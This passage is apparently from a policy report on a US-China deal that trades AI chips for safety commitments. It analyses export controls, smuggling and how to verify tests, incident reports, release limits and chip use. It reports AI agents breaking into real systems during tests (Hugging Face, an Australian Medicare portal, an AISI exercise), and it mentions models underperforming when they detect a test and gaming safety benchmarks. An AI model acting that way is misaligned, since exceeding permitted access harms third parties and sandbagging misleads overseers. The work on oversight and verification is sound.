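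Another part of the rule now requires a licence to export advanced chips to Indonesia, Malaysia, Singapore, Thailand and Brazil, five countries from which the Bureau thinks chips are especially likely to be diverted. Exports are exempt if the chips are for a company with its headquarters or ultimate parent in the United States and the exporter files the required reports. Even with that exemption, an American company needs a licence to rent large amounts of compute in those countries to Chinese customers. The rule also makes it harder for chip designers in restricted countries to have advanced chips made at foreign factories.

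The Bureau will review applications to serve Chinese customers case by case, without a stated presumption of refusal, so Washington could license a particular data centre in return for a safety commitment. The rule controls exports, so it apparently doesn't cover chips that stay in data centres in the United States. Washington could therefore let Chinese customers rent chips there while refusing to let them do so in Malaysia.

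The terms may still change, because the Bureau is taking comments on the rule until 19 January 2027. Morrison Foerster describes some of the Bureau's claims about the legality of earlier rentals as contestable. Enforcement will depend on foreign governments, and the Bureau threatens those that tolerate evasion with import restrictions and tighter chip controls.

### What China can get without a deal

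A deal is worth only what it adds to the chips that Chinese companies could make, smuggle or rent without it. Nobody outside China knows exactly how large that supply is. The Trump administration estimated that Huawei could make 200,000 Ascend AI chips in 2025, while the research firm SemiAnalysis put the figure at about 800,000. Phillips-Robins and Tan cite this fourfold difference as a problem for any policy based on a ratio, since officials who guess wrong could approve or block a year's worth of orders.

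Smuggling may have supplied China with as many chips as Huawei did. *No Red Flags* (Nanos, Patel and Sherman, 2026) cites SemiAnalysis data showing that more than 1.5 gigawatts of restricted Nvidia chips ended up in China. If each chip, with its share of cooling and other equipment, draws 1.5 to 2 kilowatts, that is roughly 750,000 to 1 million chips. They probably arrived over several years, but most are likely stronger than Huawei's.

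In *Covert Compute*, a report from the Washington research group C4ADS, Kondi (2026) used Chinese government records and Southeast Asian trade data to trace restricted Nvidia chips to their likely users. The chips took several routes, including purchases by universities and shipments through Southeast Asia. Kondi also examined the owners of a company that had imported $4.6 billion worth of chips and was already under American scrutiny.

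Smuggling reduces the value of anything Washington offers, because Chinese companies won't press their government to make promises in return for chips they can buy from a middleman. Washington could therefore increase its leverage by enforcing the existing rules before it offers anything. Rhodium Group also considers closing smuggling routes a prerequisite for a coherent policy, whether Washington wants to trade with China or isolate it. On 23 November the Commerce Department put Megaspeed, the Singapore company suspected of diverting chips, on its export blacklist with six other Southeast Asian entities.

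The scale of legal rental is even harder to estimate, but the market has reacted to the prospect of losing it. The Business Times reports that Asian data centres have been looking for American clients to replace Chinese demand. The price of renting an Nvidia B300 chip fell from $7.72 an hour at the end of October to $7.19 in November. This 7% fall is weak evidence of a reaction, since rental prices also depend on new supply.

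Moonshot's case gives a better idea of what renting compute is worth to a single developer. The company usually releases a major model every six months, and it expects to take a year or more if it loses all its overseas compute, according to people familiar with the matter cited by The Business Times. If each new model were equally close to the frontier at release, a one-year interval would make Moonshot's newest model three months older on average, which equals Asia Society's highest estimate of the whole American lead. With less compute, the models would probably also be weaker at release.

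Moonshot's sources were anonymous, and a company that wants Washington to relax a rule or Beijing to supply more chips has reason to exaggerate the harm. But Z.AI faces a similar delay. It had hoped to finish GLM-5.5 by the end of the year, and the new restrictions could push the launch into the first quarter of 2027 or later. Still, Z.AI released GLM-5.4 in late November, and the company says a new design lets this 750-billion-parameter model match models with 2 trillion to 3 trillion parameters. Better methods may therefore make up for some of the missing chips.

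### Two paths to 2030

Rhodium Group estimates how the gap in compute would change under two American policies. In the first, President Trump takes a transactional approach and lets Chinese companies rent compute through American hyperscalers. In the second, the administration and Congress enforce strict controls on remote access and smuggling, and cancel the H200 licences. The table gives the American installed base as a multiple of the total compute available to Chinese companies. The last row follows from the other two if the American total is the same under both policies.

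| | 2027 | 2030, if Chinese chipmaking expands successfully | 2030, if it doesn't |
|---|---|---|---|
| Rental through American companies | 7 times | 3 times | 5 times |
| Strict enforcement | 12 times | 5 times | 17 times |
| China's compute with rental, compared with strict enforcement | 1.7 times as much | 1.7 times as much | 3.4 times as much |

The multiples with rental are lower than the 9 to 12 that Phillips-Robins and Tan give for early 2026, probably because Rhodium Group includes compute that Chinese companies rent abroad. All the figures for 2030 depend on guesses about factories that China has not yet built or equipped, so comparing the columns is more useful than any single number.

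By these figures, American access is worth twice as much to China in 2030 if its own chip industry disappoints. Chinese leaders who trust Huawei's plans will see little reason to promise much in return for access. Those who doubt the plans should be willing to promise more, but they can't easily admit their doubts in a negotiation.

The figures also suggest why Beijing might refuse an offer that would help its AI companies now. If Beijing accepted, and cheap American compute drew so many customers away from Chinese chipmakers that their expansion failed, China would be behind by a factor of five in 2030. If it refused and the expansion succeeded, it would be behind by the same factor, but Washington could not switch off China's chips. Refusing is risky, though, because if the expansion failed anyway, China would be behind by a factor of 17.

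China would do best by using American compute while protecting its own chipmakers, which leads to the factor of three. This is awkward for a chips-for-safety deal, because Washington would lose leverage as the plan succeeded. Rhodium Group thinks neither policy is likely in its pure form. It expects Washington to waver between them, because it fears Chinese retaliation and because White House advisers gain and lose influence, while Beijing keeps working towards self-reliance.

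### The H200s in Hong Kong

Beijing has already had to decide what a limited offer of American chips is worth. By May 2026, Washington had approved H200 sales to ten Chinese companies, including Alibaba, Tencent and ByteDance. In July, *US licenses widen Nvidia H200 access in China, but shipments remain minimal* (Li, 2026) described deliveries as negligible. According to AsiaOne's *Nvidia chips pile up in Hong Kong as China withholds import approval* (2026), about 600,000 H200s were in storage in Hong Kong by early November because Beijing would not approve large-scale imports to the mainland.

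Those 600,000 chips have about as much processing power as 790,000 of Huawei's 910Cs. That is roughly a year of Huawei's output by SemiAnalysis's estimate for 2025, or about four years by the Trump administration's.

Beijing's refusal was only partial. In July officials told Alibaba, ByteDance and DeepSeek that they could buy some H200s, according to *China to let AI firms buy Nvidia H200s, Information says* (The Straits Times, 2026). Each company had to say how many it wanted and why. The total might come to fewer than 200,000, less than half of what the companies had asked for, according to *China Weighs Reversing Its Own NVIDIA Ban* (Zafar, 2026). *Nvidia H200 Chips Reach China in Small Shipments* (Deccan Chronicle, 2026) reported that ByteDance and Tencent had each received about 10,000 by mid-August.

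The American licences were far more generous, apparently allowing each company up to 100,000 chips. But most of each allowance had to stay outside the mainland, according to James (2026) in *H200 AI GPUs finally reach China under case-by-case import licenses*. Those chips were of little use to the companies because Hong Kong lacks the electricity to run so many, according to Tom's Hardware's *First Nvidia H200 shipments reach China*.

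Chinese companies clearly wanted more chips. AsiaOne reports that by the end of October sellers in mainland China were asking more than 6 million yuan for a server with eight H200s, about three times the price a year earlier. Servers with the newer Blackwell chips, which Washington still bans, were offered for more than 20 million yuan. ByteDance, Alibaba and Tencent had also ordered more than 3 million RTX Pro 5500 cards, a weaker Nvidia product that complies with the export rules, at a combined list price of over $35 billion. The H200 price shows that the chips are scarce, but not how much of the scarcity Washington caused, because Beijing was also holding back supply.

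Beijing's desire to protect Chinese chipmakers explains most of this. Officials reportedly wanted companies to use the H200s for training, where Chinese chips are weaker, and to prefer Chinese processors for inference. A government trying to keep customers for Huawei would be expected to make that distinction. Analysts quoted in *Game-changer?* (Feng, 2026) similarly thought that Beijing wanted to "temporarily ease the training bottleneck" without giving up on self-sufficiency.

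Fear of dependence probably played a part too. The Straits Times mentions concerns about cybersecurity, and AsiaOne attributes the stockpile to Beijing's reluctance to rely more on American technology. But a government guided mainly by that fear should also have stopped its companies from renting chips abroad, since Washington could cut off rentals even more easily. Beijing allowed this until Washington intervened. It may have done so because chips in Malaysia don't take sales from Huawei inside China, or because it wanted the best available models quickly and judged the risk acceptable.

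A third possibility is that Beijing held back to get better terms, such as permission to buy Blackwell chips. The timing is consistent with this, since Beijing loosened its limits between the May and September summits. But China has given no public sign of asking for anything in return. If it was bargaining, it did so while leaving its own companies short of chips for months. The November rule then made American supply look even less reliable, which gave Beijing more reason for caution whatever its original motive.

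Chinese companies want the chips, but Beijing would have to accept the tests and release limits, so a deal would have to appeal to Beijing. ByteDance may value an H200 at several times its list price, but Beijing has turned down hundreds of thousands of them that came with no safety conditions. The deal imagined at the start, 200,000 H200s in return for tests, would offer Beijing nothing it can't already have. Washington would need to offer something better, such as newer chips or licensed rental, or first withdraw the H200 licences and then offer to restore them.

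### Do the controls still bind?

Nvidia's Jensen Huang and others argue that tighter controls push China towards self-reliance, and that Washington would gain more influence by keeping China dependent on American compute. Hale (2026), in *US export controls actually helped China iron out tech supply chain 'chokepoints'*, describes a report that found Chinese companies had benefited from the restrictions. Controls could plausibly have this effect, because Chinese cloud companies that can't buy Nvidia chips become customers and testers for Huawei's inferior ones, which they would otherwise have little reason to help improve.

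The H200 episode weakens the second half of Huang's argument. Washington loosened its controls, and Beijing blocked most of the resulting sales to protect its own industry. If Beijing rations whatever Washington allows, looser rules alone can't make China dependent. They might have done so before 2022, when Beijing had less reason to expect a cutoff. *What China's rumored limited reopening to Nvidia's H200 implies* (Hsiao 2026) also connects Beijing's decision to both American leverage and the Chinese push for independence.

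There is good evidence that the chip shortage still holds Chinese developers back. *Moonshot AI's Kimi K3 faces GPU crunch amid US-China tech rivalry* (Shen, 2026) reports that Moonshot stopped taking new subscribers for Kimi K3 in July because it lacked the compute to serve them. Overseas rental was still legal at the time. Demand for a popular new model can exceed supply anywhere, so the pause alone is weak evidence, but together with the grey-market prices and the delays at Moonshot and Z.AI it makes a fairly strong case.

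The controls can hold back Chinese AI while also speeding up Chinese chipmaking, because the first effect comes sooner. A developer that loses its rented chips feels the loss within months, but a new chip factory takes years to build and equip. Access is therefore probably worth most to China in the next year or two, and less after that if its factories succeed.

How much those years matter depends on recursive self-improvement, the use of AI to build better AI. Rhodium Group expects that models may soon be able to build their successors without human help, though today's models can't. If that gives the leader a decisive advantage, a year of compute in 2027 could be worth more to Beijing than a decade of it later. Beijing might then promise a great deal to get it, but Washington would also have more to lose by selling. If the effects come gradually, both governments have less at stake in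 any single shipment, and a trade on ordinary commercial terms is easier to imagine.

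## Could promised tests, incident reports and release limits be checked?

Washington could withdraw chips or rentals over a broken safety commitment only if it noticed the breach. In the earlier example, the buyer's yearly chance of being caught had to be about 7% if the seller could withdraw all the access, and 44% if it could withdraw only half. Outsiders would spot a dangerous model on a download site within days, but they might never learn that a company in Beijing had skipped a test. Inspectors would check limits on training mainly through the chips, which is a separate problem.

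### What a promise to test has to specify

A promise to "test frontier models for biological risks" would be almost impossible to break, because a developer could briefly run an easy test on an early version and truthfully report that it had tested the model. An enforceable clause might require the developer to run a named set of biology and hacking tests 30 days before anyone outside the company can use a new model. The developer would have to test the exact version it will release, with the filters off and a minimum number of attempts, and send the scores to both governments.

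Even that clause would miss a lot. Apollo Research's *Embedded Evaluators are necessary for meaningful external testing* (2026) points out that companies often use a model internally long before they release it. Apollo, which tests models for signs of scheming, argues that tests of the final version could not have caught the incident in which OpenAI's agents attacked the AI company Hugging Face, because the incident arose much earlier in development. Singer notes that models also change after release, because developers update them and users discover new abilities.

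Officials can easily confirm that a released open-weight model is the one that was tested. The developer computes a cryptographic fingerprint of the weights, a short code that changes if anyone alters a single parameter, and submits it with the test scores. Once the developer releases the weights, anyone can compute the code again and compare. If the developer offers the model only as a service, the weights stay on its servers, and customers can't tell which version they are using.

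A model can also pass a test because the test had too few runs to reveal its misbehaviour. The UK AI Security Institute (AISI), a government body that tests frontier models, gave Anthropic's Claude Mythos 5 an exercise to retrieve protected data from a simulated network. According to Anthropic's *An alignment assessment of the UK AISI cybertesting incident* (2026), the model went beyond the exercise in nine of 43 runs and affected real people and organisations. AISI had left internet access on, as it normally did then. If every run had the same chance of going wrong, a tester who stopped after five would have had a 31% chance of seeing no problem. If a model misbehaves once in 1,000 runs, a test of 43 runs has a 96% chance of missing it.

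Tests of ability have a different weakness. A low score on a biology test may mean that the model is weak in biology, that the testers used poor prompts, or that the model detected the test and gave worse answers than it could have. Apollo Research lists models' awareness of being tested as one of the main limits of testing only the final version of a model.

American officials could test any Chinese model they can download or rent, and compare their scores with those Beijing sent. A large gap would suggest cheating, but it could also mean that the Americans were better at drawing out what the model can do. If Washington cut off chips over such a gap, it might punish an honest developer, and false alarms give every developer less reason to comply.

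### How much a cooperative developer's evidence leaves open

Anthropic has volunteered more evidence about its models than Washington could expect from a Chinese company. It publishes a regular report on the risks they pose, and METR, a nonprofit that evaluates frontier AI, reviews parts of it. In the February 2026 edition, Anthropic argued that the risk of catastrophe from models automating research was very low, but METR (2026) found that the report did not adequately support that conclusion.

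Three METR researchers then reviewed the August edition's claim that there was a low risk of catastrophe from misalignment, in which an AI system pursues aims its developers did not intend. In *Review of the "Misalignment in high-stakes settings" section in Anthropic's Risk Report*, Jurkovic, Hua and Barnes (2026) thought Anthropic was probably right, but mainly because its models were not yet capable enough to do such harm, and much less because of its safeguards and training. They called the report "far from adequate for confidently ruling out misalignment" and were not confident that their own methods would detect a higher risk.

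The reviewers relied entirely on Anthropic's internal version of the report, so they could not have found anything the company had left out of it. But that version included examples missing from the public one, and these made the reviewers think Anthropic's monitoring was weaker than it looked from outside. An American official reading a summary from Beijing would know even less than the public knows about Anthropic.

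Even with more access, it can remain unclear whether a model has crossed a threshold. Anthropic shared extensive private data for METR's *Review of the "Risks from automated R&D" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* (2026). The reviewers agreed that catastrophic risk from the July models was low, but they thought it plausible that those models had already crossed the company's own early-warning threshold. Nobody accused Anthropic of lying. If a chips-for-safety deal used a similar threshold, the two governments could disagree in good faith about whether China had crossed it, with billions of dollars of chips at stake.

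METR's *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026) discloses that Anthropic redacted more than half of the evidence METR had found most informative. Anthropic said it wanted to remove information "that could accelerate other AI developers". A Chinese developer would have the same reason to withhold such evidence from Americans, and a stronger one if it thought the American government would pass it on.

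Ajeya Cotra, who worked on METR's investigation of the Hugging Face incident, argues in *Evidence about risk should be transparent* (2026) that companies' claims about losing control of AI are too general for anyone to confirm or disprove. It is hard to tell, for example, whether a model does well on safety benchmarks because it is safe or because it learned in training to game them. She wants outside investigators to produce new evidence and publish as much of it as they can.

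This objection is strong against a deal in which China promises that its models will be safe. It is much weaker if China promises to run a particular test and hand over the score, because officials can check that without agreeing on what the score means. A deal that required specific actions would therefore be easier to enforce, but a developer could take them all and still release a dangerous model.

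### Evaluators inside the company

Outsiders would learn more if they worked inside the developer, as Amodei proposed in September. They could check safety commitments, report incidents and examine how models are trained, with the same kind of access as employees. He compared them to the supervisors regulators sometimes place in banks.

Anthropic began giving METR such access in October, according to Anthropic's *An update on independent evaluators* (2026). Boero (2026), in *Six évaluateurs indépendants s'installent chez Anthropic*, reports that six METR evaluators had moved into Anthropic and that the company could not veto their findings. But the company can require them to redact certain sensitive material, according to EconoTimes' *Anthropic Gives Six METR Employees Access to Internal AI Tools* (2026).

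Embedded evaluation is very new. Anthropic's *Partnering with Accenture on embedded evaluation* (2026) acknowledges that there are no standards for what embedded evaluators should see or how they should report. It also announces that the two companies each expect to invest at least $1 billion in such work over five years. OpenAI signed agreements with four outside assessors on 16 November. Mowshowitz (2026), in *OpenAI Somewhat Embeds Good Evaluators*, welcomed the choice of assessors but said the arrangement fell short of the employee-level access that OpenAI's chief executive, Sam Altman, had pledged.

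Critics doubt that evaluators can restrain a company that invited them in. In *Is METR A Meaningful Check On Anthropic?*, Gyges (2026) argues that METR is not, because it has too few staff and too many social ties to Anthropic, and because Anthropic can revoke whatever authority METR has. Bank supervisors differ on this last point, since a bank cannot remove them.

The point about revocation would matter less in a chips-for-safety deal, because if a Chinese developer expelled its evaluators, Washington would know the same day and could stop the next shipment. Other governments learned a good deal from North Korea's expulsion of inspectors in 2002, even though they could not prevent it.

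Getting a rival to let evaluators in at all is harder. Someone with an employee's access to Moonshot could learn how it trains its models, how much compute it has and what it plans to release, which is also what an American intelligence agency would most like to know. Beijing would probably refuse to give Americans that access. If Beijing asked to put Chinese evaluators inside Anthropic in return, Washington would surely refuse too, given its complaints about distillation. This is a severe case of Coe and Vaynman's problem, because monitoring thorough enough to catch cheating would also give away the technology.

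Competitors within one country have accepted a common evaluator. Anthropic, Google, Meta and OpenAI took part in the pilot described in METR's *Frontier Risk Report (February to March 2026)* (2026), which assessed the risk that AI agents used inside those companies would go rogue. But these companies operate under American law and could sue an evaluator that leaked their secrets.

China could instead appoint its own evaluators and send Washington their conclusions. That would protect Chinese secrets, but American officials would have to trust Beijing. A better compromise might be to use evaluators from a third country that both governments accept, and let them answer only an agreed list of yes-or-no questions, such as whether the company tested the model version with the agreed fingerprint and whether any score exceeded the limit. The answers would reveal little, but the evaluators would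 still have to see the information behind them, and both governments would worry that they might pass it on.

### Incident reports

Under a reporting commitment, each side has to disclose incidents that the other may not know about. The text would have to define an incident, which the hotline agreed in September 2026 does not do. One workable definition would cover any case in which an AI system gains unauthorized access to a computer outside its developer's control. The text would also have to say when the time allowed for reporting begins.

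An OpenAI model's breach of an Australian government website shows why the timing of incident reports matters. On 18 June 2026 the model got into a restricted portal for statistics from Medicare, Australia's public health insurance scheme. EconoTimes' *OpenAI Notified Services Australia Months After Medicare Portal Access* (2026) reports that OpenAI found no evidence that the model had reached individual records. OpenAI discovered the activity in mid-August while reviewing old training and evaluation records. It told the responsible agency on 10 September by emailing a public inbox. Kobie (2026), in *Australian prime minister says it took 'way too long'*, describes officials as furious.

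A rule requiring a report within three days of discovery would have brought the news forward by about three weeks, but two months would still have passed since the breach because it went undiscovered for most of that time. The delays continued after OpenAI's email arrived. According to Bot Mutiny's *OpenAI's agent got into a Medicare portal in June* (2026), a blog's reconstruction from press reports and OpenAI's account, staff read the email the next day, informed Australia's signals intelligence agency four days after that, and first contacted OpenAI for details on 22 September. Information Age's *Inside OpenAI's Medicare breach* (2026) also describes delays in Canberra. A report from a Chinese company would have to pass through two governments that distrust each other.

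Anthropic's first search of its own records for incidents missed one. According to Anthropic's *An alignment assessment of recent cybersecurity incidents* (2026), the company first scanned about 141,000 transcripts of hacking tests and found three cases in which Claude had broken into real systems. In August, while assembling transcripts for METR, staff noticed a set that the scan had missed, which contained a fourth case, from January. The company then searched about 481 million transcripts and found nothing else as serious. If each of the four incidents had been in a single transcript, an inspector would have had to read about 76 million transcripts at random for an even chance of finding at least one.

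A lack of reports from China would therefore be hard to interpret. Suppose Chinese developers had an average of four such incidents a year. If they found and reported all of them, a year without a report would occur by chance only about 2% of the time, so Washington would have good reason to be suspicious. But the developers might have hidden the incidents, never searched for them, or run fewer risky tests than Anthropic. A developer that didn't search could honestly report nothing, so the commitment would need to include a duty to search. Outsiders would find the search about as hard to check as the incidents.

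Governments have accepted a duty to report accidents before. They adopted the Convention on Early Notification of a Nuclear Accident in September 1986, five months after the explosion at Chernobyl. The Soviet government had announced that accident only after workers at a Swedish power station detected the fallout. Under the convention, if an accident could spread radiation across a border in amounts that matter for another state's safety, a state must "forthwith" notify those that may be affected. The convention sets no deadline in hours and does not provide for inspectors. The United States and China have both joined it.

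That convention is much easier to check than any AI equivalent would be, because radiation drifts across borders and anyone can measure it. In 2017 monitoring stations across Europe detected a cloud of radioactive ruthenium, and scientists traced it to the southern Urals, where Russia has a plant that reprocesses nuclear fuel. Russia denied that there had been an accident, though it arguably had no duty to notify anyone, since the levels over Europe were harmless.

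Unlike a nuclear accident, an AI agent's escape from a test releases no radiation that other countries can detect. If the agent breaks into an American server, the owner may not notice, or may mistake the intrusion for the work of a criminal or a Chinese spy. Beijing could deny an accident or pass off a deliberate attack as one. As with the nuclear convention, a narrower commitment could cover only incidents that reach foreign systems. Victims would then have some chance of detecting an unreported incident, but the deal would leave out accidents that stay inside a company, which may give the earliest warning of a worse accident.

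### Release limits

A release limit could ban developers from publishing the weights of any model that scores above an agreed level on an agreed test. It could allow them to offer such a model as a service with filters, and it could restrict how they use it themselves. Outsiders would be much more likely to notice a breach of some of these provisions than of others.

Publication is the easiest to detect, because developers publish weights for people to download. American officials could have the files within hours and test them within days. A company might publish anonymously or claim the weights were stolen. The deal could close that loophole by counting any publication as a breach, whoever was responsible. This would also give developers a strong reason to guard their files.

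But an open-weight release can't be undone. Washington could stop the next shipment of chips, and every copy of the model would keep working. A high chance of detection can deter China from allowing a release, but it doesn't protect anyone if the release happens anyway. Inspectors who find extra uranium in a plant usually have weeks or months before it could be made into a bomb. To get a similar warning with AI, officials would have to test the model before its weights were public.

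Moonshot's latest release happened to provide such an interval. The company offered Kimi K3.1 Pro through its apps in late October 2026 and promised to release the weights by 4 November. Maier (2026) noted in *Kimi K3.1 Pro* that nobody outside the company could check its published figures until then. But customers could question the model themselves, so officials could have spent about eleven days looking for dangerous abilities before the release became permanent. A deal could require a longer interval and give both governments access to the model with its filters off.

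Moonshot had also voluntarily limited the model's hacking ability. It announced the cut amid growing fears that autonomous AI could greatly increase hacking, according to AsiaOne's *Moonshot curbs hacking ability in new Kimi model* (2026). Constantin's *Moonshot releases Kimi K3.1 Pro and says it cut its hacking skills* (2026) reports that the company left cyberattack material out of the training data, which lowered the model's score on a hacking test from 90.5% to 81%. The previous model had scored 33%, so Moonshot gave up about a sixth of the possible improvement and still released a model far better at hacking than the last one.

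Outsiders with the weights can repeat the test and check whether the model scores about 81%. Unless Moonshot also gives them the version trained with the missing material, they can't confirm the 90.5% or tell how much the company held back. Any promise to "reduce" a dangerous ability would have this problem. A fixed ceiling avoids it because testers need only the released model, though they would also have to try training the missing skills back in, since anyone who downloads the model can do the same.

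Filters on a model offered as a service are harder to check. An American tester can open an account and ask for help with a pathogen, but a developer could give known testers a stricter version. Filters can also fail by accident. According to a security blogger's account of Anthropic's report, *Anthropic's August 2026 Risk Report* (2026), the company disclosed a previously unnoticed eleven-month gap in a classifier meant to guard against chemical and biological misuse. An outsider who found a similar gap in a Chinese service could not tell whether it was an accident.

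Limits on internal use would be very hard to check. Anthropic's *Risk Report* (2026) describes Model 2, a system that the company used only internally and judged slightly more capable overall than Mythos 5. The public knows about Model 2 because Anthropic chose to describe it. If a Chinese company built a similar system and didn't disclose it, Washington would have to rely on spies, leaks from employees or signs of unusual computing activity.

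### What rivals could share safely

Some of these checks would be easier if American and Chinese researchers designed them together, but working together could also help each side build more dangerous AI. *In Which Areas of Technical AI Safety Could Geopolitical Rivals Cooperate?* (Bucknall, Siddiqui and colleagues, 2025) compares four kinds of joint work and argues that verification methods and common protocols are less risky than shared infrastructure or joint evaluations.

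Verification can be fairly safe because it confirms a claim that both sides already know. For example, inspectors might check whether a company trained a model on a particular dataset without asking what else it has. Bucknall and colleagues compare this to the Open Skies Treaty, under which countries photographed one another's territory from the air with certified sensors of an agreed resolution. A partner might hide a flaw in a jointly built tool to fake compliance later, so the paper suggests developing such tools in the open and paying people to find flaws.

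The two governments could agree on a protocol that defines what counts as an AI incident, how serious it must be to require a report, and which details the report must include. This would make the existing hotline much more useful. It would also reveal almost nothing about either country's models, because such protocols mostly record what both sides already know.

Evaluations are riskier because a developer can improve a model with the same special techniques that testers use to draw out everything it can do. Bucknall and colleagues give the example of telling a model to "think step by step", which testers found useful and some developers later built into their products. A good test of hacking ability also gives a developer something to aim for. Yet if the two sides don't share these techniques, they will find it hard to agree on how thoroughly a developer must test, and harder to tell an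 honest score from one produced by careless testing.

A sealed test might avoid some of these problems. American officials would supply questions, a Chinese developer would supply a model, and both would run inside a secure system that released only the score. Bucknall and colleagues cite early demonstrations that such systems can keep test data private. The fingerprint would show whether an open-weight model released later was the one tested. Officials would still not know whether the company had a stronger model it hadn't submitted.

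### Which promises are easiest to check?

The table ranks the commitments by how likely Washington would be to notice a breach, assuming it had no inspectors inside Chinese companies. These probabilities are rough judgements, since nobody has yet tried to enforce such promises between rivals.

| Promise | What outsiders could observe | Chance of noticing a breach | Main weakness |
|---|---|---|---|
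| Not to publish the weights of models above a ceiling | The published files | Very high | Nobody can recall the copies |
| To report true scores for open-weight models | The same tests, run again | High if the scores are far off | Honest testers can get different scores |
| To filter models offered as a service | Answers given to ordinary accounts | Moderate | Developers can treat testers differently |
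| To report incidents that reach foreign systems | Intrusions that victims notice | Low to moderate | Hard to trace to an AI system |
| To test and limit internal models, and report internal accidents | Leaks and intelligence | Very low | A breach may leave no outside trace |

The chance of detecting a violation of the first two promises would probably be at least 44%, the level needed when Washington can withdraw only half the value of access, so these promises could accompany a sale of chips. For the next two, the chance might reach 7% but probably not 44%, so they suit rented compute better. For promises about internal models, it would probably be less than 7%. A strict limit on internal use would need an even higher chance of detection than other promises, because a developer would give up more by obeying it.

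The ranking favours protection against the danger that Mallaby emphasises, in which criminals or terrorists download a powerful model. It offers much less protection against an agent that escapes while a company is still training it. A ban on publishing weights might even keep a larger share of the most capable Chinese models inside companies, where fewer people can misuse them but outsiders can't examine them.

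## Could the use of chips be checked across a whole country?

A company can store a finished model on a few hard drives, but it needs thousands of chips running for weeks or months to train one. Governments could therefore limit training by capping the number of arithmetic operations that go into a model, and verify compliance by checking the chips.

Suppose a developer links 10,000 chips that can each perform 10^15 operations a second, roughly the speed of an H200. Chips spend much of their time waiting for data, so they might average 40% of that speed. A run of 100 days lasts 8.64 million seconds, so the total is:

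**10,000 × 10^15 × 0.4 × 8,640,000 ≈ 3.5 × 10^25 operations**

The same arithmetic gives the size of the secret cluster that inspectors would have to find. The table shows how long hidden chips of this speed would take to reach three possible limits.

| Hidden chips | 10^22 operations | 10^24 operations | 10^26 operations |
|---|---|---|---|
| 16 | 18 days | 5 years | About 500 years |
| 1,000 | 7 hours | 29 days | 8 years |
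| 10,000 | 42 minutes | 3 days | 289 days |
| 100,000 | 4 minutes | 7 hours | 29 days |

A cheat who trains a model for a year needs about 80 chips to reach 10^24 operations and about 8,000 to reach 10^26. At 1.5 to 2 kilowatts per chip, 8,000 chips draw 12 to 16 megawatts, which an electricity company would notice. Eighty chips draw about as much as a supermarket. A lower limit on operations stops more training, but inspectors have to search much harder to enforce it.

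### Registers and inspections

Governments could begin with a register of each chip's serial number, owner and location. Owners would report sales, moves and breakdowns, and inspectors would check a random sample of the register against the chips in the racks, rather than examining every chip. If a buyer had secretly moved 10,000 of 200,000 chips, a random sample of 60 serial numbers would include at least one missing chip about 95% of the time.

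Inspections can only reveal that chips have been moved if the buyer can't bring them back before the inspectors arrive. Rehman (2026) objects in *Basic Problems With the Chip Security Act* that an American bill on chip tracking mentions "periodic" audits but doesn't require random or short-notice ones.

Washington can do little of this in China today. The conditions on H200 licences remain hard to audit and enforce once the chips are in the country, according to the Institute for Security and Technology's *A Changing Export Control Landscape* (2026). Nvidia visits customers' sites after delivery to check that its products are still there, but American officials can make such visits in China only if Beijing agrees.

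### Locating a chip by signal delay

Between visits, inspectors could check a chip's location by timing a signal. A server called a landmark, at a known place, sends the chip a random number. The chip signs the number with a secret key stored in its hardware and returns it, and the landmark measures the delay.

Signals travel through optical fibre at about 200,000 kilometres a second. In a 10-millisecond round trip, a signal can cover at most about 2,000 kilometres, so the chip must be within about 1,000 kilometres of the landmark. The owner can make the chip seem further away by delaying the reply, but can't make it seem nearer. If a landmark in Singapore gets a reply within 10 milliseconds, the chip can't be in Shanghai, which is about 3,800 kilometres away.

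IAPS's *Location Verification for AI Chips*, an introductory paper from an American think tank, found this to be the most promising way to locate chips. AI Frontiers' *Can “Location Verification” Stop AI Chip Smuggling?* cites research suggesting that fewer than 500 landmarks would give good accuracy worldwide. It also reports that Nvidia would need to update only the chip's firmware (its built-in software).

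The Center for AI Safety Action Fund, which campaigns for location checks, estimates that they are accurate to about 50 miles. Voltgrid News' *NVIDIA Location Verification for Non-US Neoclouds; Tool Covers 100K GPUs* (2026) cites an estimate by Georgetown University researchers of about 20 miles at best. Either would be accurate enough to reveal that a chip sold to Malaysia is in Shenzhen, but not that a chip licensed for a commercial data centre in Beijing has moved to a military one across the city. Location checks also can't show who is using a chip, so a customer in China could still be using one that stays in Malaysia.

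Someone with physical access to a chip might also extract its key and load it into another device near the landmark. That device would answer the signals while the real chip worked somewhere else. Tee and Happel, in *GPU Fingerprinting for Location Verification*, propose identifying each chip by the peculiarities of its hardware instead. Their method identified chips with up to 100% accuracy, but only in small tests.

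Nvidia's Fleet Intelligence tool lets customers verify the identity and location of their chips for American audits. On 30 November 2026, Nvidia said it would require chip-rental companies outside the United States to use the tool (Martin, 2026, *Nvidia To Use Fleet Intelligence Tool To Combat GPU Smuggling*). It covers more than 100,000 chips. But according to Voltgrid News, only Nvidia's Blackwell and later chips support the signed reports it relies on. The H200s that the US government has licensed for China are a generation older than Blackwell.

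### The Chip Security Act

American lawmakers introduced the Chip Security Act in May 2025 to make checks of this kind compulsory for exported AI chips. In March 2026, the House Foreign Affairs Committee passed the version that Rehman quotes. It would give the Commerce Department a year, up from 180 days in the original bill, to require a "chip security mechanism" on exported chips. Commerce could choose location signals, site audits or other methods. The bill would also let Commerce keep a register of every exported chip's location and user. Rehman wants the register to be compulsory, partly because inspectors could use it to verify a later treaty.

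The Semiconductor Industry Association, to which Nvidia belongs, called the tracking requirements "new, untested, and potentially infeasible". Representative Bill Foster, a former chip designer who co-sponsored the bill, says Nvidia's staff told him privately that they could meet the requirements, according to Newsroom America's *Nvidia Privately Told Lawmaker Chip Tracking Is Feasible, Despite Industry Group's Doubts* (2026). Nvidia did not confirm this, but two and a half weeks later it decided to require foreign customers to use Fleet Intelligence, which makes Foster's account more believable.

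The bill is close to becoming law. On 3 December 2026 Senator Tim Scott, who chairs the Senate Banking Committee, agreed to attach it and two other export-control bills to the annual defence bill. His was the last approval needed, according to *US Congress Moves to Ban Blackwell Chip Sales to China* (Faisal, 2026). Congress has passed a defence bill every year for more than half a century. The final text had not appeared by 4 December.

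The Act is designed to catch chips that reach China illegally, so Washington could not use it to learn what a licensed Chinese buyer does with its chips. One of the other two bills would ban sales of Blackwell-class chips to China for at least 18 months, which would restrict what Washington can offer in a chips-for-safety deal.

### Checking what the chips are doing

An inspector who finds 10,000 chips in the right building still doesn't know whether the developer is using them to answer customers' questions or to train a new model. The developer could keep a record of each training run, including the data, the settings and copies of the model's parameters saved at regular intervals. The inspector could then pick one interval at random, repeat the training from the copy saved at its start, and check whether the result matches the next saved copy.

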